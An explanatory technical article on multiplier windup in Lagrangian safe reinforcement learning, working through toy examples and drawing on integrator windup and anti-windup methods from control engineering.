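# Multiplier windup and over-conservative policies in Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning

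## How a learned penalty weight enforces a cost limit

Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a simulated robot, to collect as much reward as it can while keeping a separate measure of harm, the cost, below a set limit. They multiply the cost by a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the product from the reward. During training, they raise the weight while the agent breaks the limit and lower it while the agent keeps to it, so past violations add up in the weight. If the agent violates the limit badly enough early in training, the weight can climb far above the level needed to enforce the limit, and the agent then keeps giving up reward to reduce a cost that is already low enough. Researchers call this windup, borrowing the name of a similar fault in control engineering. The usual symptom is an over-conservative policy, one whose cost is well below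 the limit and whose reward is well below what the agent could collect within the limit.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Training changes its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state) with the sole aim of increasing the total reward. A designer who also wants safety can subtract a fixed penalty for each collision, but has to choose its size. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no formula gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent remains unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn anything.

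In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%. A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 on torque was too small for the humanoid robot, which averaged 28.5%, but too large for a running robot called HalfCheetah, which averaged 13.9% and earned a reward of −0.4. With a weight that adapted during training, HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit.

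### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a cost limit d. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode (its return) and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The task is then to

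maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. Theoretical papers mostly discount the costs of later steps, whereas Ray and colleagues add up the costs over an episode without discounting. In their benchmark, a step has a cost of 1 if the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so d = 25 allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so one episode may have a cost of 60 if the others are low enough to keep the average at or below 25.

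The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximizing L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. Almost any existing algorithm can therefore maximize L, which is much of the reason the method is popular.

It remains to find λ. The training procedure minimizes L over λ while it maximizes L over the policy. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), and a gradient step downhill, with step size η and a cut-off at zero, gives the basic dual update:

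λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)).

If λ starts at zero and the cut-off never applies, then after k updates λ equals η times the sum of the k differences between cost and limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this as integral control, in which the correction is proportional to the accumulated error. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a memory of the constraint deficit. If an iteration goes 50 over the limit, that excess stays in the sum until later iterations have gone a total of 50 under it. The cut-off at zero makes the memory lopsided because it limits the credit an agent can build up by staying under the limit.

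### A toy problem

A made-up example with one cost and no noise shows what the multiplier should do. Suppose the best return achievable at expected cost c is 10√c, and no policy costs more than 100. For a given multiplier λ, the best policy maximizes 10√c − λc. Setting the derivative 5/√c − λ to zero gives c = 25/λ², capped at 100.

| Weight λ | Cost of the best policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 100 | 100 |
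| 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 |

With a limit of d = 25, the optimal multiplier λ* is 1 and the best feasible return is 50. A weight of 2 also yields a feasible policy, but with half the return.

The dual update converges to λ* here if training reaches the best policy for the new weight after every update. With η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0, the first policy has a cost of 100, which is 75 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.75. The best policy for that weight has a cost of 44.4, so λ rises to 0.94. The next updates raise it to 0.97 and then 0.99, approaching λ* = 1 from below. With this step size, λ can overshoot only if training has not reached the best policy for the current weight.

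### λ* as a price

In the toy problem, raising the limit from 25 to 26 would raise the best return from 50 to 50.99, a gain of almost exactly one unit of return per unit of allowed cost. λ* is this rate. In general, where the curve of best return against cost is smooth, λ* is its slope at the limit. It is measured in units of return per unit of cost, so doubling all rewards doubles it.

The return an agent loses for each unit of cost removed differs greatly between tasks. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) traced the curve of return against cost for eight benchmark tasks by training agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10. They also trained agents with the dual update at several cost limits, and those runs allow a rough estimate of the tradeoff. In a task where a robot drives to a series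 of goals, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the average return from 22.8 to 6.6, or about one unit of return per unit of cost removed. In a button-pressing task, the same change lost only about a quarter of a unit of return per unit of cost. The tradeoff can also change within a task. For a robot that circles, the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. A multiplier tuned for one task and limit is therefore a poor guide for other tasks or limits.

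The price can also be zero. Raise the toy limit to 120, and the policy that simply maximizes reward, at a cost of 100, is feasible anyway. Permission to incur still more cost is worth nothing, so λ* = 0. The general rule is complementary slackness:

λ* · (J_C(π*) − d) = 0,

where π* is the best feasible policy. Either its cost sits exactly at the limit or the price is zero. A training run that has settled with λ well above zero and cost well below d breaks this rule, so its weight and its policy cannot both be optimal.

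### Why the multiplier should move slowly

The dual update uses the cost of the current policy, but the exact gradient uses the cost of the policy that is best for the current λ, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. The two agree only once the policy has had time to adapt, so convergence proofs put the policy and the multiplier on two timescales. Tessler and colleagues require step sizes that shrink so that the ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's goes to zero. The policy then trains against a nearly constant weight, and each multiplier update uses the cost of a policy that has nearly finished adapting.

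Even under these conditions, Tessler and colleagues prove only that the method converges to a feasible fixed point, which need not be the best feasible policy, and they have to assume that every local minimum of the cost is feasible. Stooke and colleagues note that when the penalty weight changes slowly, many iterations may violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect. They also note that the update is prone to oscillation.

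Implementations follow the conditions assumed in the proofs only loosely. Spoor and colleagues used a multiplier step size of 0.035 and batches of 20,000 environment steps, with 20 rounds of policy optimization per batch. With one multiplier update per batch, a run of 35 million steps has 1,750 multiplier updates. Whether 20 rounds are enough for the policy to adapt to the new λ depends on the task and on how much λ changed.

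### What zero duality gap guarantees

Maximizing L over policies and then minimizing the result over λ does not always give the best feasible return. The difference between the two values is the duality gap. In the toy problem with d = 25, the largest value of L for λ ≥ 0.5 is 25/λ + 25λ. This is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 50. The best feasible return is also 50, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes in general, on two conditions: rewards and costs stay within finite bounds, and some policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had earlier established a result of this kind for the linear programs that describe such processes. It is not an obvious result, since return is not a concave function of the policy. The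 proof gets around this by describing each policy through the share of discounted time that it spends in each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both linear in those shares, and any blend of two policies' shares belongs to some third policy. The curve of best return against cost therefore never sags below a straight line between two of its points, and a curve of that shape has a well-defined price at every limit that some policy can meet with room to spare. (One of the curves that Spoor and colleagues measured, for a hopping robot, flattens and then steepens again above a cost of about 300. An exact curve cannot do that. Imperfectly trained policies, or the smoothing of noisy runs, would explain it.)

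For neural-network policies, a duality gap can remain. Paternain and colleagues bound it by a multiple of the network's approximation error, so a sufficiently flexible network makes it small. The bound does not carry over when the designer does not know the environment exactly and wants a policy that works across a range of possible transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is positive but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

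A zero duality gap means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. It does not imply that training can find the best policy for a given weight, which is hard with neural networks, or that λ* identifies the right policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a three-state example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two states but earns reward only in the third. Both optimal multipliers are 1, and at those weights all three states contribute equally to the Lagrangian. Every policy therefore maximizes it, including those that ignore the constraints. If either multiplier rises above 1, the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian stays permanently in the state with the larger multiplier.

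The dual update then keeps moving the agent from one place to another. The time spent in each place averages out correctly over the whole run, but no single policy from the run is a solution, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration can leave the user with a bad one. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained policy and multiplier together by gradient steps, the policy switched about 8,000 iterations after one multiplier crossed 1. This delay let the multiplier grow larger than it did with a policy that could switch immediately. The toy problem has no such ties, since each weight above 0.5 determines a single cost, and this makes it easier to isolate the problems caused by the multiplier itself.

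### PPO-Lagrangian and the benchmark tasks

Most later work modifies PPO-Lagrangian, a version of the method that combines the dual update with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Ray and colleagues benchmarked it on Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robots: a point-like robot, a car and a four-legged walker. The robots drive to goals, press buttons or push a box, and they incur cost for mistakes such as entering hazard zones or touching fragile objects. Eighteen of the environments have constraints, and all the constrained runs used d = 25, which became a customary limit.

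Across those 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian ended training with an average of 2.6% of the excess cost and 24% of the return of unconstrained PPO. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recomputes its penalty from scratch at every update, kept 78% of the return but also 59% of the excess cost. PPO-Lagrangian was clearly better by the usual ranking, in which any agent that meets the cost limit beats any agent that doesn't. The averages don't show how much of the lost return was unavoidable under the limit. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero to the precision reported. Ray and colleagues attribute the constrained methods' poor results on that robot to difficulty in learning to walk safely at all.

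Many later experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite with similar navigation tasks and a set of velocity tasks, in which robots run as fast as they can under a speed constraint. Spoor and colleagues tested four tasks of each kind, and a limit of 25 appears in both groups, although the same number can be lenient in one task and severe in another. They ran PPO-Lagrangian from the OmniSafe software library, where it is listed as PPOLag. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation warns that users must set the starting value of λ and its learning rate by hand. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may violate the limit.

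## Integrator windup in control engineering

The dual update is an integrator, and control engineers have long had to deal with windup in integrators. Their integrators are usually part of a controller that holds a measured quantity at a target, called the setpoint. For example, a heating controller subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint and uses the difference, the error e, to set how far a steam valve opens.

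The simplest controller moves the valve in proportion to the error. In *The power of external-reset feedback*, Shinskey (2006) gives the example of a tank whose inlet valve stands half open when the level is on target. If the outflow needs any other valve position, the level has to settle off target, because only an error can move the valve away from half open. Operators used to remove this offset by adjusting the half-open position by hand, which they called resetting. In 1929 "Doc" Mason of the Foxboro Company made the adjustment automatic. The modern form is the proportional-integral (PI) controller, which computes at each time step

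I ← I + K_i e,

v = K_p e + I.

The integral state I is a running sum of past errors. It stops changing only when the error is zero, so a loop that settles has no offset. Åström and Hägglund (1995), in *PID Controllers*, estimate that more than 95% of the control loops in process industries use controllers of this family.

### Saturation and the stored sum

The controller requests an output v, but a valve cannot open further than fully open. The actuator, the device that carries out the request, delivers

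u = max(u_min, min(v, u_max)).

When v lies outside the limits, so that u and v differ, the actuator is saturated. Feedback then stops working, because the valve stays where it is even if the temperature changes. The controller still keeps adding up the error. Åström and Hägglund explain that the integral can become very large, and that the error must then have the opposite sign for a long time before the loop returns to normal. In the strict sense, windup is the continued growth of an integral state while its output stays at a bound.

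To illustrate the delay, let K_p = 0, K_i = 1 and u_max = 10, so that v is the sum of the errors, and let the error be +2 for 20 steps. The sum reaches 10 at step 5, which puts the output at its limit. The other 15 steps don't change the output, but they raise the sum to 40. If the error then changes to −1, the sum falls by 1 per step, and the output stays at 10 for 30 more steps before it starts to drop.

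If the controller clamps the stored sum at 10, the first step of negative error lowers the sum to 9, and the output falls at once.

Without an output limit, the sum would still have reached 40, and so would the output, but the output would have started to fall on the first negative error. It would have taken just as long to return to 10, which is the ordinary slowness of an integrator. Strict windup adds a period in which the output does not respond at all.

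The clamp has to act on the integrator's stored sum. In *Anti-Windup PID Example*, Jeppu (2026) notes that programmers very often put it after the integrator, which keeps the output at 10 but leaves the stored sum at 40.

In a real loop the error depends on the output, so a late response causes further errors. Åström and Hägglund simulated a PI controller after a setpoint change large enough to saturate the actuator. The integral kept growing until the error first crossed zero. The integral was then so large that the actuator stayed at its limit. The measured value far overshot the setpoint, and the control signal switched between its two limits several times before the loop settled.

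Shinskey describes an industrial case in which operators charged a chemical reactor cold, with the temperature controller running and a separate valve blocking the steam. The controller could not warm the reactor, so its integral term rose to the maximum. Once the operators let the steam in, the control valve stayed wide open until the temperature had passed the setpoint. With a reaction that produces its own heat, the overshoot could ruin the whole batch.

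Makers of analog controllers knew integrator windup well and, according to Åström and Hägglund, often kept their solutions as trade secrets. Engineers rediscovered the problem when they moved to digital controllers. Hall, Hodel and Hung, in *Variable Structure PID Control to Prevent Integrator Windup*, know of no published treatment earlier than a 1967 paper by Fertik and Ross. By 1989, when Åström and Rundqwist published *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It*, there were so many ad hoc schemes that a general procedure was needed to unify them.

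### Bounding or freezing the integral

The clamp in the example is the most direct remedy:

I ← max(I_min, min(I + K_i e, I_max)).

This method requires choosing bounds, and Hall and colleagues call the choice "not always clear". They used the actuator's limits. Even then, v can exceed the limit because the proportional term K_p e is added to I. A bound that is too tight is worse, because at zero error the integral has to supply the whole output. If holding the setpoint takes an output of 8 and the bound is 6, the error never goes away.

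Some early systems needed no bound on the integral because a motor drove the valve directly. The valve's position was the integral, so the integral stopped accumulating when the valve reached the end of its travel.

Conditional integration leaves the bounds out and stops the sum whenever the actuator saturates:

I ← I + K_i e if u = v; otherwise I stays as it is.

Stopping integration whenever the output saturates requires no tuning, but the controller can get stuck. In the example, the sum goes from 10 to 12, the output saturates, and integration stops. When the error turns to −1, the sum is still 12 and the output is still saturated, so integration never resumes. Åström and Hägglund warn that a large integral can hold a controller at a non-zero error in this way. Their alternative freezes the sum only if the next update would push the output deeper into saturation, that is, if e(v − u)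 > 0. Negative errors can then reduce the sum, and in the example the output drops below 10 on the third step.

Freezing the integral has another drawback when a controller is inactive for a long time. In some plants, several controllers can operate the same valve, but only one does so at any moment. Shinskey objects that an inactive controller's frozen integral gradually stops matching the load on the process, so the controller takes over with an outdated value.

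### Back-calculation

Instead of stopping the sum, the controller can feed the gap between the delivered and the requested output back into it:

I ← I + K_i e + (u − v)/T_t.

When v is below the limit, the gap u − v is zero and the rule is ordinary integration. When v is above the limit, the gap is negative and reduces the sum at a rate set by the tracking time T_t, counted here in steps. The controller needs the value of u, either from a sensor on the actuator or from a model of the actuator's limits.

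If the error stays constant during saturation, the sum stops rising when the two added terms cancel, which happens at

v = u_max + K_i T_t e.

With T_t = 5 and an error of +2, the sum settles at 20. This is still above the limit of 10, but the excess no longer depends on how long saturation lasts. After 2,000 steps the sum would still be 20, whereas without protection it would be 4,000.

The rules give these results in the example:

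| Rule | Stored sum after 20 steps of +2 | First step at −1 with output below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40 | 31st |
| Sum clamped at 10 | 10 | 1st |
| Frozen whenever saturated | 12 | never |
| Frozen only if saturation would deepen | 12 | 3rd |
| Back-calculation, T_t = 5 | 19.6 | 5th |
| Back-calculation, T_t = 1 | 12 | 1st |

A very short tracking time can cause problems when there is noise, even though it performs best in the table. Åström and Hägglund caution that in controllers that also respond to the error's rate of change, a brief spurious error can saturate the output and accidentally erase the integral. A common rule for PI controllers sets the tracking time T_t equal to the integral time T_i = K_p/K_i.

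Some older devices turn out to be back-calculation with this setting. In Shinskey's preferred scheme, external-reset feedback, the integral is a delayed copy of the output actually delivered:

I ← I + (u − I)/T_i.

Below the limit, u − I equals K_p e, so the rule reduces to the usual integral. In saturation, I drifts towards the limit and stops there. *SPPID* (2026) gives Lagrange multipliers a rule of the same form. Åström and Hägglund consider setting the tracking time constant equal to the integral time (T_t = T_i) often too slow.

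### Changing the setpoint or restarting the integral

Windup after a setpoint change starts with an error too large for the actuator to correct quickly. An operator can avoid it by moving the setpoint r towards its goal in steps of at most δ:

r ← r + max(−δ, min(r_goal − r, δ)).

If δ is small enough, the output never reaches its limit, but the response is slower. Åström and Hägglund add that limits on the setpoint tend to be conservative. These limits also don't protect against disturbances, which can saturate the actuator even when the setpoint is constant.

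The conditioning technique of Kinnaert, Hanus and Henrotte (1987) corrects the integral only during saturation. The controller works out which setpoint would have led it to request exactly the output that the actuator delivered, and updates its integral as if that had been the setpoint. For a PI controller, this "realizable" setpoint is r + (u − v)/K_p, and using it in the integral update is equivalent to back-calculation with T_t = T_i. Peng, Vrancic and Hanus (1996) reviewed methods for this family of controllers in *Anti-windup, bumpless, and conditioned transfer techniques for PID controllers*. They recommended conditioning for usual applications, but preferred a method with a tunable parameter where the actuator's limits are very tight.

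Engineers can also discard the sum and start from a chosen value, I ← I_0. Shinskey's solution for the cold reactor was a switch that replaced the integral with a preset value while the output was saturated. The operator set this value near the output the process would need once warm, about 50% in Shinskey's example. If the preset is too low, the temperature falls short of the setpoint at first. The temperature overshoots if the preset is too high, and a preset of 100% gives no protection.

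The method therefore depends on a good estimate of the integral's final value and on resetting at the right moment. If the controller in the numerical example reset its sum to 5 whenever it passed 10, the output would drop to 5 with the error still at +2, climb back to the limit and drop again. A proportional term can hold the output at the limit through a reset, but this controller has none. Shinskey describes a similar cycling of the switch when the deviation from the setpoint is small.

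Integrator windup is easier to prevent when a shutdown is planned. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) considers a heating controller left running from 22:00 to 06:00 while the heating plant is off. After the restart, the controller's integral term saturates the valve, and the room stays too warm for a sustained period. The review's preferred remedy is to switch the controller off along with the plant.

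### Choosing between the remedies

*A Unified Framework for the Study of Anti-Windup Designs* (Kothare, Campo and colleagues, 1993) starts from a two-step procedure in which the designer first designs the controller as if the actuator had no limits, then adds a correction that acts when the actuator reaches them. The paper shows that all the linear time-invariant schemes then known, in which the correction is a fixed linear function of the signals, are special cases of one structure. Conditional integration and presets fall outside this structure, as Hall and colleagues point out, because switching the integral on and off makes the controller nonlinear.

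The framework does not determine which method is best, so choosing one depends on tests. Hall and colleagues compared six methods on a simulated electric furnace whose heating voltage could not exceed 10 volts. All six did better than no protection. Back-calculation did poorly with a feedback gain of 1, because the error kept increasing the sum while the correction reduced it. With a gain of 100, it nearly matched their own method, which switches the error off during saturation and drives the sum to the edge of the limit.

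In a much wider comparison, *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026) found less support for fast correction. They simulated processes that respond to the controller after a delay, and scored each scheme by its total absolute error over the run. When a setpoint change saturated the actuator briefly, the delay was short and the controller was aggressive, back-calculation with T_t = T_i did best. Removing the whole excess at once gave up to 65% more error, because the actuator left its limit while full output was still useful. When the delay was as long as the process's time constant, T_t = T_i did worst, by up to 7%. It was also often the worst at recovering from a disturbance, where the best tracking time was always shorter than T_i. They conclude that no scheme is best everywhere. The ranking depends on the process, how aggressive the controller is and how far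 it saturates.

When a process has several inputs, saturation can also cause harm by changing the ratio between them, a problem separate from integrator windup. In a doctoral thesis, Campo (1990) simulated a process with two inputs, each limited to ±15, and two outputs. After a setpoint change, both outputs overshot by about 500% and then undershot by about 100%. Anti-windup compensation removed the undershoot but not the overshoot, because clipping each input separately had changed the ratio between them, and this process was very sensitive to that ratio. When Campo scaled both inputs down together, which preserved the ratio, the overshoot disappeared as well.

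## Why the multiplier stays high after the limit is met

Under the dual update, the multiplier λ peaks around when the agent becomes safe. It rises in every iteration that exceeds the cost limit, so it cannot start to fall until the cost drops below that limit. Stooke and colleagues recorded this in a run with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200. The cost and λ both oscillated, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind, as the output of a pure integrator would be.

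The longer the violation lasts, the higher the multiplier's peak. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) notes that a long infeasible period leaves a large multiplier, and that if the multiplier then falls too slowly, training enforces the constraint beyond the required level. Long infeasible periods are likely with deep networks because the policy network must first learn which actions avoid the cost, and until then raising the multiplier has little effect. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that when a constrained behaviour takes long to discover, its multiplier can grow very large.

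### How fast λ can rise and fall

The multiplier can rise by η(J_C − d) per iteration, which is limited only by the highest cost an episode can have, but it can fall by at most ηd, because cost cannot drop below zero.

Suppose λ starts at zero and the policy's cost stays at J_C for N iterations. λ then reaches Nη(J_C − d), and bringing it back to zero takes at least

Nη(J_C − d) / (ηd) = N (J_C − d)/d

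iterations. With an early cost of 100 and a limit of 25, unwinding takes at least three times as long as the rise. With a limit of 10 it takes nine times as long, and with a limit of 5 nineteen times. A strict limit makes λ rise faster and also fall more slowly.

In practice λ only has to return to λ*, which takes at least (λ_peak − λ*)/(ηd) iterations. If λ_peak is far above λ*, this is close to the minimum number of iterations needed to reach zero.

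The step size η cancels out of the ratio, so tuning it does not change the imbalance. A smaller η lowers the peak if the violation lasts equally long, but the violation may well last longer because the penalty takes more iterations to grow large enough to change the policy. According to the benchmark paper *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a high multiplier learning rate causes excessive oscillation and a low one slows convergence.

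### The toy problem with a slow learner

In the toy problem with a limit of 25 and λ* = 1, λ did not overshoot as long as the policy adapted immediately to each new weight. Suppose instead that the policy's cost stays at 100 for the first 100 iterations, whatever the weight, and that from then on the policy is the best one for the current weight.

With η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.75 per iteration and reaches 75. The best policy at that weight has a cost of 25/75², or about 0.004, and a return of 50/75, or about 0.7, compared with a best feasible return of 50. λ can then fall by at most 0.25 per iteration.

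| Iterations since the policy first responded (approx.) | λ | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 0.004 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 200 | 25 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 260 | 10 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 281 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 294 | 2 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 302 | 1.1 | 20.7 | 45 |

λ takes roughly 290 iterations to fall to 2, and the return is then still only half of what the limit allows. λ falls almost linearly, but the return is 50/λ, so it stays at or below 5 for about 260 iterations and then climbs from 5 to 45 in about 40. On a plot of the return alone, this looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden recovery. If the run were stopped at iteration 300, after λ had risen for 100 iterations and fallen for 200, the agent would be very safe but would earn only 4% of the achievable return.

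The example understates the problem because its policy responds late only once. If the policy always responded to the value λ had 100 iterations earlier, λ would fall to zero before the policy relaxed. The policy would then return to a cost of 100, and λ would climb to about 75 again. Each cycle would last about 500 iterations, with the cost at 100 for about a fifth of them and under the limit for nearly all the rest. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in practice, where delay makes the multiplier swing between penalizing too little and overshooting, so training alternates between violations and overly conservative policies.

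### When the cost settles just under the limit

The bound assumes that the cost drops to zero, which makes λ fall as fast as possible. If the cost settles at 24, with the limit at 25, λ falls by only 0.01 per iteration. Going from 75 to 2 then takes 7,300 iterations, 25 times as many as at zero cost.

This can happen at a high λ if some cost is unavoidable, for example because the robot's sensors miss some hazards or its random exploratory moves sometimes hit them. Write c_min for the lowest cost the policy can reach. λ then takes at least (J_C − d)/(d − c_min) times as long to fall to zero as it took to rise. With c_min = 24, the factor is 75 instead of 3. If c_min is above the limit, no policy is feasible and λ rises without end.

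Convergence proofs do not rule out such slow falls. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) proves that, beyond some point in training, the multiplier λ cannot rise while it is above a threshold and the policy meets the constraint. If the policy violates the constraint while λ is above the threshold, λ can rise only by an amount that shrinks to zero. The theorem sets no minimum rate of decrease, so a λ that falls by 0.01 per iteration satisfies it. It also applies only to late iterations, after an unsafe start has already raised λ.

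### A limit of zero

When d = 0, λ can never decrease, because the most it can fall per iteration is ηd. It equals η times all the cost the agent has incurred since training began. A perfectly safe policy therefore only keeps λ constant, and a single violation late in training raises it permanently.

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained agents to run the heat pump of a simulated house in Brussels on as little electricity as possible. The cost measured how far the room temperature was outside a comfort range, the limit was zero, and λ had a cap of 100. They trained Lagrangian versions of the standard algorithms SAC and DDPG five times each, and λ ended at the cap in all ten runs.

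With SAC, the Lagrangian agents used 33% more energy than agents trained at a fixed weight of 2, and their comfort violations were 43% lower. With DDPG, they used 30% more energy and their violations were 11% lower. Agents trained at a fixed weight of 100 used even more energy, so the extra consumption is what one would expect from such a large weight. Avoiding each kelvin-hour of discomfort also took much more energy than it did at lower weights. Between fixed weights of 0.05 and 0.4, it took at most 0.003 kWh per square metre, while going from a weight of 2 to the Lagrangian agents took 0.13 with SAC and 0.39 with DDPG.

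However, episodes could start outside the comfort range and the house had no cooling, so no policy could meet a limit of zero. No finite λ* therefore existed, and the multiplier's climb to the cap was not an overshoot. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that a positive limit would let the multiplier settle but would also change the requirement.

Some methods give λ another way to fall. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) also uses a violation measure that cannot be negative, so it multiplies λ by a factor slightly below 1 whenever a batch contains no violation. With a factor of 0.99, λ would fall from 75 to 2 in about 360 updates without a violation.

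### Strict and loose windup

In the strict sense used in control engineering, the basic dual update does not wind up. It stores only λ, so any bound on λ also bounds the accumulated sum.

The cut-off at zero therefore clamps the integrator at its lower end. *SPPID* explains that without a clamp, the stored sum of an inactive constraint would decrease without bound. In the toy problem with a limit of 120, even the policy with a cost of 100 meets the limit, so each iteration would subtract 0.2 and the sum would reach −200 after 1,000 iterations. If the environment then became more dangerous and the cost rose to 140, λ would take another 1,000 iterations to become positive, whereas with the cut-off it rises at the first violation.

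λ often has no upper bound. Stooke and colleagues project it only at zero, as do Tetteh and Fleming in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026). Strict windup can occur in variants that compute λ from a separate sum and then clip λ. *BCPPO* (2026) guards against this by leaving the sum unchanged whenever an update would push λ further past its cap or further below zero. The paper proves that the sum cannot grow in that situation, and notes that this does not prove that training converges.

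Safe RL researchers usually use "windup" more loosely, to mean that past violations keep λ high after the agent has met the limit. The control analogy still explains much of this. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) models training as a feedback loop in which λ is the control input, the cost is the measured quantity, and λ lags behind changes in the policy. Early in training, λ climbs because the policy cannot yet avoid cost, much as the integral in Shinskey's cold reactor climbed because a closed valve kept the steam out.

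The analogy is less exact once the agent is safe. An overheated reactor produces a large error of the opposite sign, which quickly reduces the integral. In safe RL the cost cannot fall below zero, so the error cannot fall below −d. In the toy example, the error is −24.996 for the λ = 75 policy and −24.75 for the λ = 10 policy. λ therefore falls at almost the same speed in both cases, although it is 75 times too high in the first and 10 times too high in the second.

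Once a valve is fully open, further growth of the integral only delays the response, but growth in λ keeps changing the agent's objective. In the toy problem, the return at λ = 75 is less than a seventh of the return at λ = 10. Finally, a valve has much the same effect on the temperature each time it opens, whereas a policy's response to λ depends on what it has learned so far. The table above does not show this effect, because the policy in it recovers as soon as λ falls.

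### How a high weight can stop learning

The policy update follows the gradient ∇J_R − λ∇J_C. If the two gradients are equally large, then at λ = 75 the reward supplies 1/76 of the total, or 1.3%. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* warns that very large multipliers also cause very large policy updates, which destabilize training. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ to keep the step size steady, but the reward's share stays at 1.3%.

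Sampling noise makes the imbalance worse. The algorithm estimates the reward and cost gradients from a limited batch of episodes, and λ multiplies the sampling error in the cost gradient along with the gradient itself. Even when the agent is already safe and the true cost gradient is small, the sampling error multiplied by 75 can outweigh the reward gradient.

A high weight also discourages exploration. If a trip to a goal earns a reward of 1 and has a 2% chance of incurring a cost of 1, its expected value to the agent is 1 − 0.02λ, which is 0.98 at λ = 1 and −0.5 at λ = 75. At any weight above 50, the agent does better by staying where it is. It can reduce the penalty further by making its actions less random, because random movements sometimes end in a hazard.

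PPO-Lagrangian learns only from episodes that the latest policy produced. If the robot barely moves, it reaches no goals in those episodes, and the networks that estimate future reward train on the same uninformative data. When λ drops back below 50, the trip is worth making again, but by then the agent may hardly ever try it. Meanwhile, λ keeps falling and may reach zero before the agent has relearned the task. The agent then relearns it with no penalty on cost, and the violations start again.

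Some agents with a high λ avoid this collapse. When a batch contains no cost, λ has almost no cost gradient to multiply, so the reward drives the policy update almost alone. A reward that increases with every step towards the goal can then get the robot moving again. Safety Gym has a small reward of this kind as well as a large one for reaching the goal. Collapse is most likely where rewards are rare and every useful action carries some risk of cost.

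### Evidence from training curves

Stooke and colleagues plotted return, cost and the multiplier for the button-pressing robot in runs of 40 million steps. The cost oscillated when the multiplier's step size was 0.001. Raising the step size to 0.1 removed the oscillations but lowered the final return. At this larger step size, the multiplier repeatedly jumped between very low and very high values over the first 500 iterations. Stooke and colleagues tentatively infer that these swings caused the lower return.

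The jumps fit the bound on how fast λ can fall. With η = 0.1 and d = 200, that bound is 20 per iteration, so λ does not stay high for long. The damage came from repeated short periods of heavy penalty, whereas in the toy problem it comes from a single long one. The curves do not show how much the robot explored, so they cannot confirm that lost exploration caused the damage.

In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) measured a prolonged case of this in a car-following task with a 99.9% safety requirement. The integral stayed high and the reward stayed poor after the policy had become fully safe.

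The clearest measurement of slow recovery comes from outside reinforcement learning. Sohrabi and colleagues trained an image classifier under a limit on its density, the share of its parameters that remain active. Denser networks classify better, so the best network that meets the limit is right at it. With a limit of 30% and the basic dual update, density fell far below the limit early in training and then partly recovered. It ended at about 16%, 13.9 percentage points under the limit, even though the multiplier had dropped to zero by then and no longer penalized density. Training accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 97.4% for another update that ended almost exactly at the limit.

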